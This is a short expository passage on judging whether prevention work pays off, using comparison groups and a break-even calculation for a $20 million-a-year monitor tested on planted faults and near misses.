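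**Comparison groups** show what happened to similar organisations that did less prevention. Italy and Du Pont's 23 other plants were both used this way, and both also show the method's limits. Organisations that do less may still benefit from others' work, and they may differ in ways that affect the result. The group also has to be large enough for accidents to occur. If a developer without a safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, an analyst who follows five such developers for ten years should expect 0.05 disasters. Comparison groups are therefore better suited to small, frequent failures.

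An estimator can report the cost of safety work alongside its break-even point and any evidence that it works. A monitor that costs $20 million a year breaks even if it prevents one $200 million accident every ten years. That is plausible if it catches most planted faults and stops several serious near misses a year. If it has caught few planted faults and nobody has recorded a near miss, the developer should find out whether it works before spending another $20 million.
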